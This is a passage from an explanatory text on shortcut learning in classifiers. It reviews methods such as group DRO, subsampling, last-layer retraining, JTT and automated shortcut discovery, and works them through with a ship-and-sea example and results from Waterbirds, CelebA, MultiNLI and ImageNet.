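The gain on the squares was very large, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers had trained the embedding network to output the position and brightness of the square and the brightness of the background, so the system could change each one separately. On portraits, where the system had to find such properties in a general-purpose network, accuracy rose by only 4 points and was less than 1 point above the best alternative. The study also does not give worst-group accuracy, so accuracy may be low for some group even where the average is high.

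The system's clearest advantage was speed. It made about 12 portraits per second, while another method, SCE, took about 50 seconds for each. But 92% of SCE's portrait edits reversed the classifier's answer and passed a check by a second classifier, compared with 42% of the faster system's. Training on SCE's edits also improved the network slightly more than training on the faster system's edits.

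### Checking an edit

The second classifier in that check was trained to imitate the first. It can detect an edit that fools only the first classifier with invisible noise, but it may share the first classifier's shortcut. If both predict hair colour partly from gender, an edit that changes only gender could pass as a change of hair colour. A person therefore has to confirm the label independently of the classifiers.

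Kaushik and colleagues read every edited review and rejected about 2%, mostly because the opinion had not changed. For the inference examples, three other workers judged each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Bender and Morik reduce this work by having the teacher judge similar edits as a group. With four directions, five classifiers and 1,000 edits for each combination, the teacher would make 4 judgements instead of 20,000. This makes large datasets practical, but a single judgement for a whole group can miss individual faulty edits.

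A generated copy can have the correct label and still differ from the original in more than the intended property. Bender and Morik note that older generators sometimes altered eyebrows along with hair colour. A generator trained on the fleet archive might have learned to associate rough water with patrol boats, and could add a little grey paint to the ferry whenever it roughens the sea. The engineer can subtract the original from the copy and look for changes outside the water, or measure properties such as hull colour and size across all the pairs. A small change that happens in every pair matters more than a large random one, because only a consistent change can become a shortcut.

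Editing may also leave a trace. As with simulated pictures, a network that recognises copies could follow the sea rule on originals and reverse it on copies. If every photograph has a sea-switched copy and the network recognises copies with accuracy t, this strategy is right in a share

0.95t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.05 + 0.9t

of the pictures. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it succeeded 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A trace that clear would make the strategy 75% accurate in the fleet, which is less than the hull's 90%. The trace becomes the better cue once the network recognises more than about 94% of the pictures correctly, and generated images may well be that easy to spot.

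The engineer can measure t before training the ship classifier by training a separate network to tell copies from originals. If t is high, the engineer can run each photograph through the generator twice, once with calm water and once with rough, and train only on the results, so that every picture contains the trace.

Some pairs can be made without a generator. For a contrast set about photographs, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues looked for a similar picture with a different answer. A fixed camera at a harbour entrance could photograph the same ferry on a calm day and a rough one. It could also photograph a ferry and a patrol boat passing through the same water within minutes of each other. These pairs would be imperfect because the light and the angle would differ slightly, but the spray, the wake and the tilt of the hull would be real.

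## Balancing the groups already in the data, 2019 to 2026

An engineer who can't take new photographs or edit the old ones convincingly can still use the 50 exceptions in the fleet archive. The engineer can give them more weight in training, or use fewer of the other 950.

*Subsampling* keeps every photograph in the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each other group. For the fleet, this leaves 25 photographs per group, or 100 of the 1,000. *Reweighting* keeps all 1,000 but multiplies each photograph's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the archive. An exception gets a weight of 1/0.025, or 40, and a usual photograph gets 1/0.475, or about 2.1, so each exception counts 19 times as much. With either method, predicting from the water alone is now right half the time, no better than guessing.

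Subsampling and reweighting both need some examples that break the usual pairing of ship and sea. If each kind of ship always appeared with the same kind of sea, the smallest group would be empty, so subsampling to its size would keep nothing, and reweighting would have no exceptions to give more weight. Balancing only the classes is easier because the class labels already exist, but it would change nothing here because the fleet already has 500 ships of each kind.

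### Waterbirds and its four groups

Researchers usually test these methods on the Waterbirds benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or lake and 5% in a forest, and did the reverse with the landbirds. *ExMap* (2024) gives the sizes of the four training groups, one for each combination of bird type and background.

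| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Some later papers print these sizes with the two class names swapped, but the original paper describes the group of 56 as waterbirds on land. Because landbirds are more common overall, a land background predicts the class better than a water background does. In this dataset, 98% of birds on land are landbirds, while 85% of birds on water are waterbirds.

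*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists another 1,199 pictures for validation (choosing between trained models) and 5,794 for testing. In both sets, half of each class is on land and half on water, so the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues point out that an engineer would normally split off validation pictures at random. Those pictures would have the same imbalance as the training set, making the choice of model less reliable.

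A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues tried to raise that figure with *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group DRO computes the average loss in each group separately and minimises the largest of these averages:

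minimise over θ: max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} loss(θ; x_i, y_i).

Here θ is the network's weights, and n_g is the number of pictures in group g. The next table applies both objectives to the fleet, for a sea rule that gives its answer a probability of 95% and a hull rule that gives 90%.

| Rule | Loss on usual photographs | Loss on exceptions | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
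| Hull | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Ordinary training favors the sea rule, which has a lower average loss, while group DRO favors the hull rule because the loss on its worst group is much lower.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies each weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size and the loss is that group's, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With η at 0.1, the sea rule's loss on exceptions would raise their weight by 35% in one step, before rescaling, while the weight of the usual photographs would rise by 0.5%. Unlike in reweighting, the weights depend on how badly the network is doing on each group, so a rare group that is easy to classify gets little extra weight.

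Minimising the largest group loss was not enough on its own. A large network can fit every training picture by memorising the exceptions, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. That leaves almost nothing to minimise, even if the network does badly on new exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong *regularisation*, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They either raised the penalty on large weights, to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds, or stopped training after one pass through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test pictures from Waterbirds and CelebA, the celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare.

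| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the rare groups. A network that cannot fit every picture gets the lowest average loss by fitting the common groups and misclassifying the rare ones. Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA until the researchers added regularisation, as the memorisation argument predicts. But it gained 17 points on Waterbirds without regularisation, so memorisation does not explain the whole result there.

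Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers responded by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training pictures in the group. This term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 as for one of 3,498, so the network has to fit the small group more closely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

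They also compared group DRO with reweighting, tuning each method separately. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and reweighting reached 88.0%. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which negation suggests contradiction, group DRO reached 77.7% and reweighting 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

### Why a larger network can do worse after reweighting

Once a network has memorised a photograph, giving that photograph extra weight has little further effect, and copying it adds nothing new to memorise. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by training networks of increasing size on reweighted data.

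On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test pictures in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data misclassified over 60%, although their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, the model was simpler, a logistic regression on features from a fixed network. Its worst-group error was 26.6% at a moderate size and at least 42.4% once it was large enough to fit all the training data.

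Their explanation is that, among networks that fit the training data perfectly, training favours those that memorise the fewest examples. In the fleet, a network that uses the water has to memorise only the 50 exceptions, while one that uses the hull has to memorise the 100 photographs in which the hull is hard to read.

| Archive | To memorise when using the water | To memorise when using the hull |
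|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,000 photographs | 50 | 100 |
| Reweighted, same 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Subsampled to 100 | 50 | 10 |

Reweighting changes how much each photograph counts but not how many there are to memorise, so a large network still uses the water. A small network can't memorise them, so it learns the rule with the lower weighted error rate. After reweighting, that rule is the hull, with an error rate of 10% compared with 50% for the water. Subsampling makes the hull the better choice for a large network too.

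By this count, the engineer does not need to prune the archive until the groups are equal. With 400 of the usual photographs and all 50 exceptions, the network would have to memorise 50 photographs if it used the water and 45 if it used the hull. That margin is narrow, though, and the network might still use the water if the water is easier to extract.

This is consistent with the maximum-margin calculation from the earlier example, where the hull is always legible. The table shows how much each source contributes to the score of a usual training photograph.

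| Archive | Water | Hull | Memorised details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,000 photographs | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Reweighted, trained to the end | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Subsampled to 100 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 900 new exceptions added | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

A classifier trained on the subsampled archive labels a new photograph by its hull, because the water has no effect and the memorised details are absent. But the hull's effect is small, so a chance resemblance to a memorised photograph could outweigh it. Collecting the missing combinations, if the engineer can, gives a much stronger result.

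Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of the argument for a linear model. The model's worst-group error was at least two thirds when it had enough parameters to memorise the training data, and could be under a quarter when it did not. The proof requires exceptions to be rarer than about 1 in 2,000, but simulations with 10% exceptions showed the same pattern.

Subsampling also worked on real pictures. The balanced version of CelebA contained only 3.4% of the training data, yet a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network. Their average errors were almost the same.

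### Simple balancing against special methods

These results raised the question of whether group DRO was worth the extra effort. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared it with plain balancing on four benchmarks. In the fourth, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a religion, gender or other identity. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

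| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Classes reweighted | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups subsampled | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The differences between the last three methods were within random variation, except on MultiNLI. Subsampling was about seven times faster than group DRO.

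MultiNLI is different because negation appears in only about 7% of its examples, so the shortcut can help with few of them. Subsampling all six groups to the size of the smallest would keep 9,126 of 206,175 examples, which is too much data to lose for the sake of removing a minor cue. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better here because it can penalise the shortcut without removing the correlation completely.

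The most surprising figure is the 85.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, because the same type of network reached only 63.7% with ordinary training in the 2019 comparison. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This wider search seems to have recovered much of the gain previously credited to special training methods.

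The success of balancing also depended on group labels for the validation pictures. Choosing models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for group DRO, 17.2 for reweighting and 10.4 for subsampling, averaged over the four benchmarks. An engineer could therefore balance the training data correctly and still pick a model that relies on the shortcut.

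In another test, with only weak regularisation and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points, reweighting 12.0 and group DRO 10.3. This fits the memorisation argument, since subsampling is the only one of the three methods that reduces the number of usual pictures.

Stopping training early makes reweighting more like subsampling. Suppose the engineer trains on 1,000 random draws from the fleet archive, with each group equally likely. Each exception appears about ten times, but only about 389 of the 950 usual photographs appear at all. Further training would add the rest and make the network more likely to rely on the water.

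### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer multiplies the features from the earlier layers by weights and adds up the results. If the earlier layers already recognise hulls, a classifier may be ignoring the hull simply because the last layer gives the water more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea by training networks in the ordinary way on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of exceptions, then evaluating them on birds against scenery and against plain grey.

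| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy with scenery | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The training data for the network in the last row included no birds on the wrong background. The network still classified birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had features that distinguished the birds, but the background outweighed them.

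Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers of a trained network and replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each.

The small balanced set does not have to come from the training data, so this method can help even when the training data have no exceptions. Held-out pictures worked better than pictures the network had already trained on. This is probably because a network's features for an exception it has memorised reflect the memorising as well as the object, which makes them a poor guide to new exceptions.

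The Waterbirds networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so they may have already learned the useful features there. The researchers therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder object below, such as an item of clothing or one of Shah and colleagues' cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of pictures, a new last layer could identify the lower object almost as well as a network trained on that object alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked for clothing but much less well for cars and trucks. A few exceptions during training can therefore help a network learn features that a later correction can use, even if the network seems to ignore those exceptions.

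Reliance on texture is harder to correct this way. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures raised the share of answers that followed shape over texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% from training the whole network on them. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a whole network trained on repainted and ordinary pictures together followed shape only 34.7% of the time. A final round of training on ordinary pictures alone undid this shift towards shape, lowering the figure to 20.5%.

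### Guessing the groups from early errors

All these methods need someone to record the background of each picture they balance. *Just Train Twice* (2021) notes that this can be extremely expensive for a whole training set, and proposes a way to guess which pictures are exceptions. The method, JTT, first trains a network briefly. If the network learns the shortcut first, most of the pictures it misclassifies will be exceptions. JTT then adds many copies of the misclassified pictures to the training data and trains a second network on the result.

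In the fleet example, a first network that used only the water would misclassify all 50 exceptions and nothing else. Including each exception 19 times would then balance the archive. But if the network also misclassified 50 usual photographs because of fog, including all 100 errors 19 times would give 950 exceptions and 1,850 usual photographs, and the water would still predict the correct label 66% of the time.

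JTT has two important settings, the length of the first training and the number of repeats, and an engineer needs group labels on validation pictures to choose them well. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing them by average accuracy lowered JTT's score by 19.7 points. Even with the labels, JTT averaged 74.1% over the four benchmarks, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 76.2% for reweighting the classes. Class weights help on CelebA because blond men belong to the rarer class, so raising the weight of blond hair raises theirs too. The fleet's classes are equal in size, so class weights wouldn't help there, and the engineer would need some way to find the groups.

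A recent method tries to separate exceptions from pictures that are simply hard. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) average a trained network's features for each class, then flag any picture whose features are closer to the average of another class than to that of its own. They repeat this with other pretrained networks, since a shortcut that is hard to see in one network's features may be obvious in another's.

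The method, called CHORD, then tests each set of flagged pictures by shrinking the features that distinguish them from the rest of their class and checking which pictures move back to their labeled class.

Suppose a patrol boat in rough water has a hull feature of 1 and a water feature of 3, and a ferry in calm water has −1 and −3. With the archive's proportions, the average ferry is at (−1, −2.7) and the average patrol boat is at (1, 2.7). A ferry in rough water, at (−1, 3), has a squared distance of 32.5 from the average ferry and 4.1 from the average patrol boat, so CHORD flags it. After the method shrinks the water feature and measures from a midpoint between the flagged and unflagged ferries, this ferry is closer to the ferries than to the patrol boats. If its hull also looked like a patrol boat's, it would still be closer to the patrol boats, and CHORD would not treat it as a useful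 exception.

CHORD retrains the last layer, drawing half of each batch from the exceptions it has found. It needs no group labels to find the exceptions or retrain the layer. Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared that use no group labels, CHORD had the highest worst-group accuracy on the four standard benchmarks. Nobody else seems to have repeated the comparison yet.

### Changing the training objective instead

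*Invariant risk minimisation*, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in their paper on coloured digits, needs data from several sources but no group label for each picture. It looks for features from which the same final classifier would be best for every source. Suppose ship and sea match in 98% of one photographer's pictures and 80% of another's. The water gives odds of 49 to 1 for the first photographer and 4 to 1 for the second, while the hull gives 9 to 1 for both, so the method should keep the hull and drop the water. If both photographers had the same habits, the method would not favour the hull. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark to compare methods of this general kind under equal conditions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite it among several comparisons that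 gave mixed results and sometimes found that ordinary training did as well as the leading methods or better.

### How many group labels each method needs

The table gives the number of group labels each method uses in the standard Waterbirds experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues used the validation pictures both to train the last layer and to choose its one setting, so they needed group labels only for those pictures.

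| Method | Labels for training pictures | Labels for validation pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or class balancing, chosen by worst group | 0 | 1,199 |
| JTT | 0 | 1,199 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0 | 1,199 |
| Group subsampling, reweighting or group DRO | 4,795 | 1,199 |

Last-layer retraining takes the same labelling effort as JTT but makes fuller use of the labelled validation pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model as well as to choose its settings.

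Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as one for glasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. An engineer without time to check the water in each photograph might similarly get some benefit from wind records.

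A shortage of exceptions is harder to overcome. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts, and left the same correlation in the validation sets. They tested the methods that needed group labels twice, once with correct labels and once with labels from a program that groups similar heat maps, the technique that uncovered the padding shortcut for aeroplanes. The program had trouble with complicated features and very small groups. The choice of model and settings was also unreliable because the validation sets contained so few exceptions.

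Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds counterfactual examples to the training set and was the only one of the five methods that did not need group labels. However, Bender had helped develop that method. The study also applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut instead of using it from the start, so it may understate what group DRO can do.

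The choice of model can be unreliable when the validation set contains few exceptions, as it would for the fleet. A random fifth of the archive would contain about five ferries in rough water. Suppose one classifier is right on 60% of such ferries and another on 80%, and that their errors are independent. With five photographs, the worse classifier would tie with the better one or beat it about 36% of the time. Validating on half of the exceptions would make the choice more reliable but leave only 25 exceptions for training.

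## Several shortcuts at once and shortcuts nobody has named, 2019 to 2026

Most of the remedies so far depend on someone suspecting that the classifier relies on the water. If the patrol boat pictures also came from an older camera and a different quay, correcting for the water leaves both cues in place. Randomly assigning the conditions in which ships are photographed, or editing the ship instead of the sea, can also remove cues that nobody suspects, but engineers often can't do either.

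### Two shortcuts in one picture

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, to see what happens when an engineer corrects only one. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars usually appear on a forest or field road, beside a rural object such as a cow.

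The two links are independent, so both cues match the car in 90.25% of the training pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The table shows the effect of subsampling by one cue or by both. The average column weights each group by its share of the training set.

| Training set | Average | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
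| Subsampled by background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampled by object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Subsampled by both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Correcting for the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with an unusual object by 30 points, and correcting for the object shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with an unusual background by 49 points.

Some of this loss follows from the odds of 19 to 1 that each cue gives on its own. In the original data, a usual background and an unusual object cancel out, so the prediction depends on the car. After subsampling makes the background uninformative, only the car counts against the object's 19 to 1 odds for the wrong class. A network can therefore do worse on these pictures without giving the object more weight than before. Subsampling by background also doubled accuracy on pictures where both cues were unusual,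 so whether it helps overall depends on which combinations the classifier will be used on.

Subsampling by both cues keeps only about 1% of the pictures, which probably explains the low average. The best of the four methods that used labels for both cues was at least 87% accurate on every kind of picture.

JTT, which guesses the groups from early errors, also corrected for one cue at the expense of the other. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 83% of balanced pictures and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT's result therefore depended on when its first network stopped training. Stopping after one pass raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds to 88% but lowered it on unusual objects to 83%. Stopping after two passes gave 71% on unusual backgrounds and 89% on unusual objects.

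Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. This method scored at least 90% on every kind of picture, but the engineer has to know both shortcuts to make the alterations.

### A watermark on cardboard boxes

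The same study found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a box factory or a contact person. No carton picture in the validation set has one. To measure the effect, the researchers made ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark over every validation picture.

A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% on the watermarked pictures, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Its average probability for "carton" rose by less than 8 points, so most of the new errors were probably labels other than "carton". The watermark covers the centre of the picture, so it may also make the object harder to recognise. The rise in carton accuracy is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop, because hiding part of a carton should not make it easier to identify.

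The researchers then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on altered pictures, one kind of alteration at a time. The figures below are in percentage points, and a network that used none of these cues would score close to zero in every column.

| Alteration in training | Accuracy lost to watermark | Carton accuracy gained from watermark | Accuracy lost to repainted textures | Accuracy lost to random backgrounds |
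|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Repainted textures | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| New backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Each alteration reduced reliance on the cue it targeted, but the evidence that it increased reliance on the other cues is weak. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 in the carton column amounts to three pictures. Most of the other increases are under one point. The effects are much larger on UrbanCars, but its shortcuts are also much stronger.

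### How quickly the groups multiply

An engineer who knows every shortcut may still be unable to balance them all, because each two-valued condition, such as old or new camera, doubles the number of groups. With two classes and ten conditions, there are 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048, groups. The table assumes 25 photographs per group, as in the smallest groups of the fleet archive. It also assumes that each condition matches the class 95% of the time, independently of the others.

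| Conditions | Groups | Photographs for full balance | Share of a class that breaks every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 16 | 400 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 | 64 | 1,600 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10 | 2,048 | 51,200 | 1 in 10 trillion |

The fleet archive has 1,000 photographs, so with ten conditions more than half of the groups would be empty. Collecting 51,200 photographs might be affordable, but waiting for the rarest combinations to occur would not work.

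Balancing the conditions in pairs is more realistic. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations in each of two classes, which makes 360 counts to equalise. This would remove the shortcut in the earlier case, where camera and water together identify the ship although neither does alone. It would not remove a shortcut that depends on three conditions, but a network is probably less likely to learn one. If the engineer can control the conditions, assigning them at random, as in ObjectNet, avoids the counting.

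### Sorting heat maps into clusters

To correct an unknown shortcut, someone first has to find it. One approach starts with heat maps. A person can't study thousands of them carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis*, which sorts them automatically:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture of one class.
2. Measure how similar the maps are to each other, and use the eigenvalues of the resulting table to look for clusters. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the maps fall into distinct clusters.
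3. Plot the clusters and have a person look at typical maps from each.

This produced four clusters for the Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another, the hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it used the copyright tag. One of these contained upright pictures and the other wide ones, because the tag sat in a different part of the frame in each format.

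Large eigenvalue gaps in the deep network's aeroplane maps also led the researchers to the padding shortcut they had missed by eye. In one cluster, the maps highlighted the border of the picture. A bright border is easier to notice across a whole cluster than in a single map, where it looks like an oddity.

Clustering works best when a classifier uses different cues for different pictures. If the fleet classifier relied on the sea in every photograph, the maps might form a single cluster, and nothing would stand out. A person looking at that cluster could still notice that the maps marked the water as relevant.

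### Searching a thousand classes

*Spurious Features Everywhere* describes a search through all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues strong enough to trigger a class when the object is absent. The method multiplies each feature in a network's last hidden layer by its weight for the class, then finds the principal components of these products (the main ways they vary) across the class's training pictures. For hummingbirds, one component responded to red garden feeders, which are fully visible in about 15% of the training pictures.

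For each component, a program starts from a plain grey image and changes it to increase the component as much as possible. If the result looks like a bird feeder and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder is probably a harmful shortcut. A person looked at ten components per class, along with the training pictures that activated each one most and their heat maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After another person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 classes.

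The researchers confirmed examples of shortcuts using real photographs that contained the cue without the object. Four classifiers labelled graffiti as "freight car", eucalyptus leaves as "koala" and jets of water as "fireboat". The fireboat shortcut can also cause errors on ordinary test pictures, because ImageNet has a class for fountains. ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure the graffiti problem, because graffiti without a train belongs to none of its classes.

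For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 such photographs each. They measured how well a classifier's probability for the class separated the photographs from real pictures of the class, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The network used in the search scored 0.63. ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate network trained on the same ImageNet classes, scored 0.80. The researchers kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores do not measure how often such errors happen on ordinary photographs.

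Once someone has marked a component as harmful, the network can ignore any support that component gives to the class. This raised the score of the network used in the search from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. For ConvNeXt-L, the score rose by only 0.016.

### Asking a language model for suspects

A language model can suggest shortcuts from general knowledge, before anyone examines the classifier. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) did this for multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The researchers asked GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear near an object, filtered the list, and used an object detector to score every picture for each remaining item. They then compared the model's answers on the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures, using three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in this picture?"

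Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. For pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often when the picture showed a street as when the picture was random. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the most influential cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent.

These gaps may overstate the effect of the cues. The gap reported for each object is the largest among all the candidates, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The gaps were still larger than random rankings of the pictures would give. But a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden, and comparing natural photographs cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the missing street.

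*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for unnamed shortcuts in text classifiers and adds an intervention to test whether the classifier relies on them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a one-line program that returns true or false. One checks whether the hypothesis contains "not", "never" or a similar word. The system keeps patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the system measures how far the classifier's probability for the linked label falls.

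For MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, the language model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. The statistical tests and a ranking then reduced these to the top 10. The table shows how many patterns remained after the intervention.

| Dataset and classifier | Patterns tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MultiNLI, RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
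| CivilComments, BERT | 10 | 10 |
| CivilComments, RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| SST-2 film reviews, BERT | 5 | 0 |
| IMDB film reviews, BERT | 8 | 0 |

The confirmed patterns for MultiNLI include negation and shared words, which researchers had found by hand years earlier. Removing the shared words lowered the probability BERT assigned to "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points. For CivilComments, the online comments dataset, the edits usually removed several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. When the system removed one pattern at a time, it confirmed 9 of the 10 for BERT.

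The pattern most strongly linked to a label in MultiNLI combines "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. The test did not confirm that either classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That is true in general, but this case is poor evidence for it because the test may have had too few examples. Only 1% of contradictions contain the pattern, and the average fall in probability was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the confirmed patterns.

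In the film reviews, the patterns were words such as "stupid" and "superb", which the classifier should use. An editor who removes "stupid" but keeps the review negative has to leave or add other negative words, so the classifier's answer should barely change. The zeros therefore show that the test does not flag useful words as shortcuts, though the classifier may still be using those words.

The confirmed patterns can also replace group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to retrain BERT's last layer on CivilComments, and worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. They compare this with 70.1% from an earlier study that used labels made by people. The patterns covered six of the eight identities that people had labelled, but missed "male" and "female".

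### Classifiers trained to disagree

An engineer can also settle which rule is right without naming any shortcut. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network with two or more final layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. Every head must classify the labelled pictures correctly, but training also pushes the heads to give unrelated answers on a separate set of unlabelled pictures. One head might then classify by the hull and another by the sea.

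Lee and colleagues minimise *mutual information*, which measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's. When the two answers are equally common, it is 0 bits if the heads are independent and 1 bit if they always agree or always disagree. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could classify the unlabelled pictures by the sea while the other always gave the opposite answer, and both would still be using the sea.

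Suppose every ferry in the labelled fleet photographs is in calm water and every patrol boat is in rough water, so both rules fit perfectly. The table gives the mutual information on different sets of unlabelled photographs.

| How often ship and sea match in the unlabelled set | One head uses the hull, the other the sea | Both heads use the sea |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
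| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

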